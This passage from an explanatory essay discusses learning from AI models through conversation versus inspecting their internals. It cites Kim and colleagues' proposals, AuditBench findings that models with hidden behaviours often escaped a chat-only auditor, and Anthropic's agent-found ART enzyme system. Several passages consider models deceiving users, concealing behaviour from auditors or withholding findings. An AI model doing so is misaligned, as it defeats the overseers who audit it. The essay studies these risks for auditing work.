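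Another proposal deals with concepts that have no human name. Researchers can add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to use it for one of its own concepts, such as what the model itself treats as a good answer. People can then use the word in conversation and ask the model about it. This could teach people knowledge that only machines have, though the model's definition of the word might be wrong or incomplete.

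These examples are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues explain why such methods would be difficult to test. The user's replies are part of the method, so two people may have very different conversations with the same model. Language models can stand in for users to some extent, but testing with them does not show what a person would learn. A conversation also leaves other researchers with no equivalent of an attribution map to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a summary at the end, which others could check.

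The approach also gives up the main safety advantage of microscope AI. A good teacher has to predict how a student will react to an explanation. Unlike a protein model that only fills in missing letters, a model that can do this can choose its words for their effect on the user. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's representation of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways.

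They do not recommend relying on conversation with a model that might be deceptive, because it could leave out important behaviour or mislead the user. They therefore consider inspective methods a better fit for audits and other high-stakes uses. They see the present as an opportunity to learn from models while most are still largely cooperative.

For a model that might deceive, they also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question it while changing its internal components. They compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. They expect it would be hard for a deceptive model to keep its story consistent with evidence from the interventions.

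*AuditBench* suggests two difficulties. When researchers pushed its models' activations towards honesty, the models often confessed to things they had not done, so what a model says under this intervention may be an effect of the intervention itself. And an auditing agent that could only chat with the models found the hidden behaviour in about a third of its runs, so many of them could apparently conceal it without much difficulty. That agent was fairly weak, however, and a skilled human questioner might do better.

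### An enzyme system that agents reported in words

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that language-model agents had made without anyone reading their activations. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic had started a biology research group that spring and built its own laboratory to test such findings.

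Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They started from over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, then chose 3,500 systems for a closer look and wrote reports on 20. The agents' combined time was 19,950 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. An hour of an agent's work isn't the same as an hour of a biologist's, but the figure gives an idea of the scale of search that microscope AI has to compete with.

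The agents found a system, now called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the row of repeats stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target.

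Anthropic's scientists then tested ART in the laboratory. The repeats produced distinct short RNA molecules during infection by a virus that attacks *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This is evidence that the repeats do something, but nobody knows what, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that it doesn't explain the mechanism.

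The controversy is mainly about whether the finding was new and how independently Claude made it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who was completing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private account. The researchers who dispute the claim say they have studied these structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026).

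Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six credited authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Because Mestre's research is unpublished, outsiders cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's.

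As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, records alone cannot show whether the finding was new, because a search of published biology would miss an unpublished dissertation.

### What a written report leaves out

Biologists can check that ART exists without reading Claude's activations, by looking for the repeats in the viral DNA and repeating the laboratory test. If an agent's finding can be checked like this, it is judged on the evidence, as the knot theorem was, and inspecting the model's internals adds little support.

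Inspecting the model might help show where the idea came from. Claude could have noticed the repeats in the DNA, drawn on related research in its training data, or followed hints in its instructions, and its report might read the same in all three cases. Kim and colleagues mention methods that list the training examples that most influenced an output, but Anthropic's records of the training data and the instructions would be more direct evidence. Researchers could also repeat the search with a model that had certainly never seen any related work.

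The agents also chose what to report. They wrote up 20 of 3,500 candidate systems, and confirming that ART is real does not show whether they had good reasons for leaving out the other 3,480. Their records may explain some of these choices, and biologists could examine a random sample of the rejected systems. But if a model were deliberately withholding findings, its written reasons would be poor evidence, and its activations might be one of the few other sources.

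Many scientific models do not output text. ESM-2 outputs amino acids, Evo 2 outputs DNA and AlphaZero outputs moves. An agent can run these models and write about the results, but without access to their activations, it can learn only from their outputs. To find out what else the models have learned, a biologist or another AI system using the same tools still has to examine their internals.
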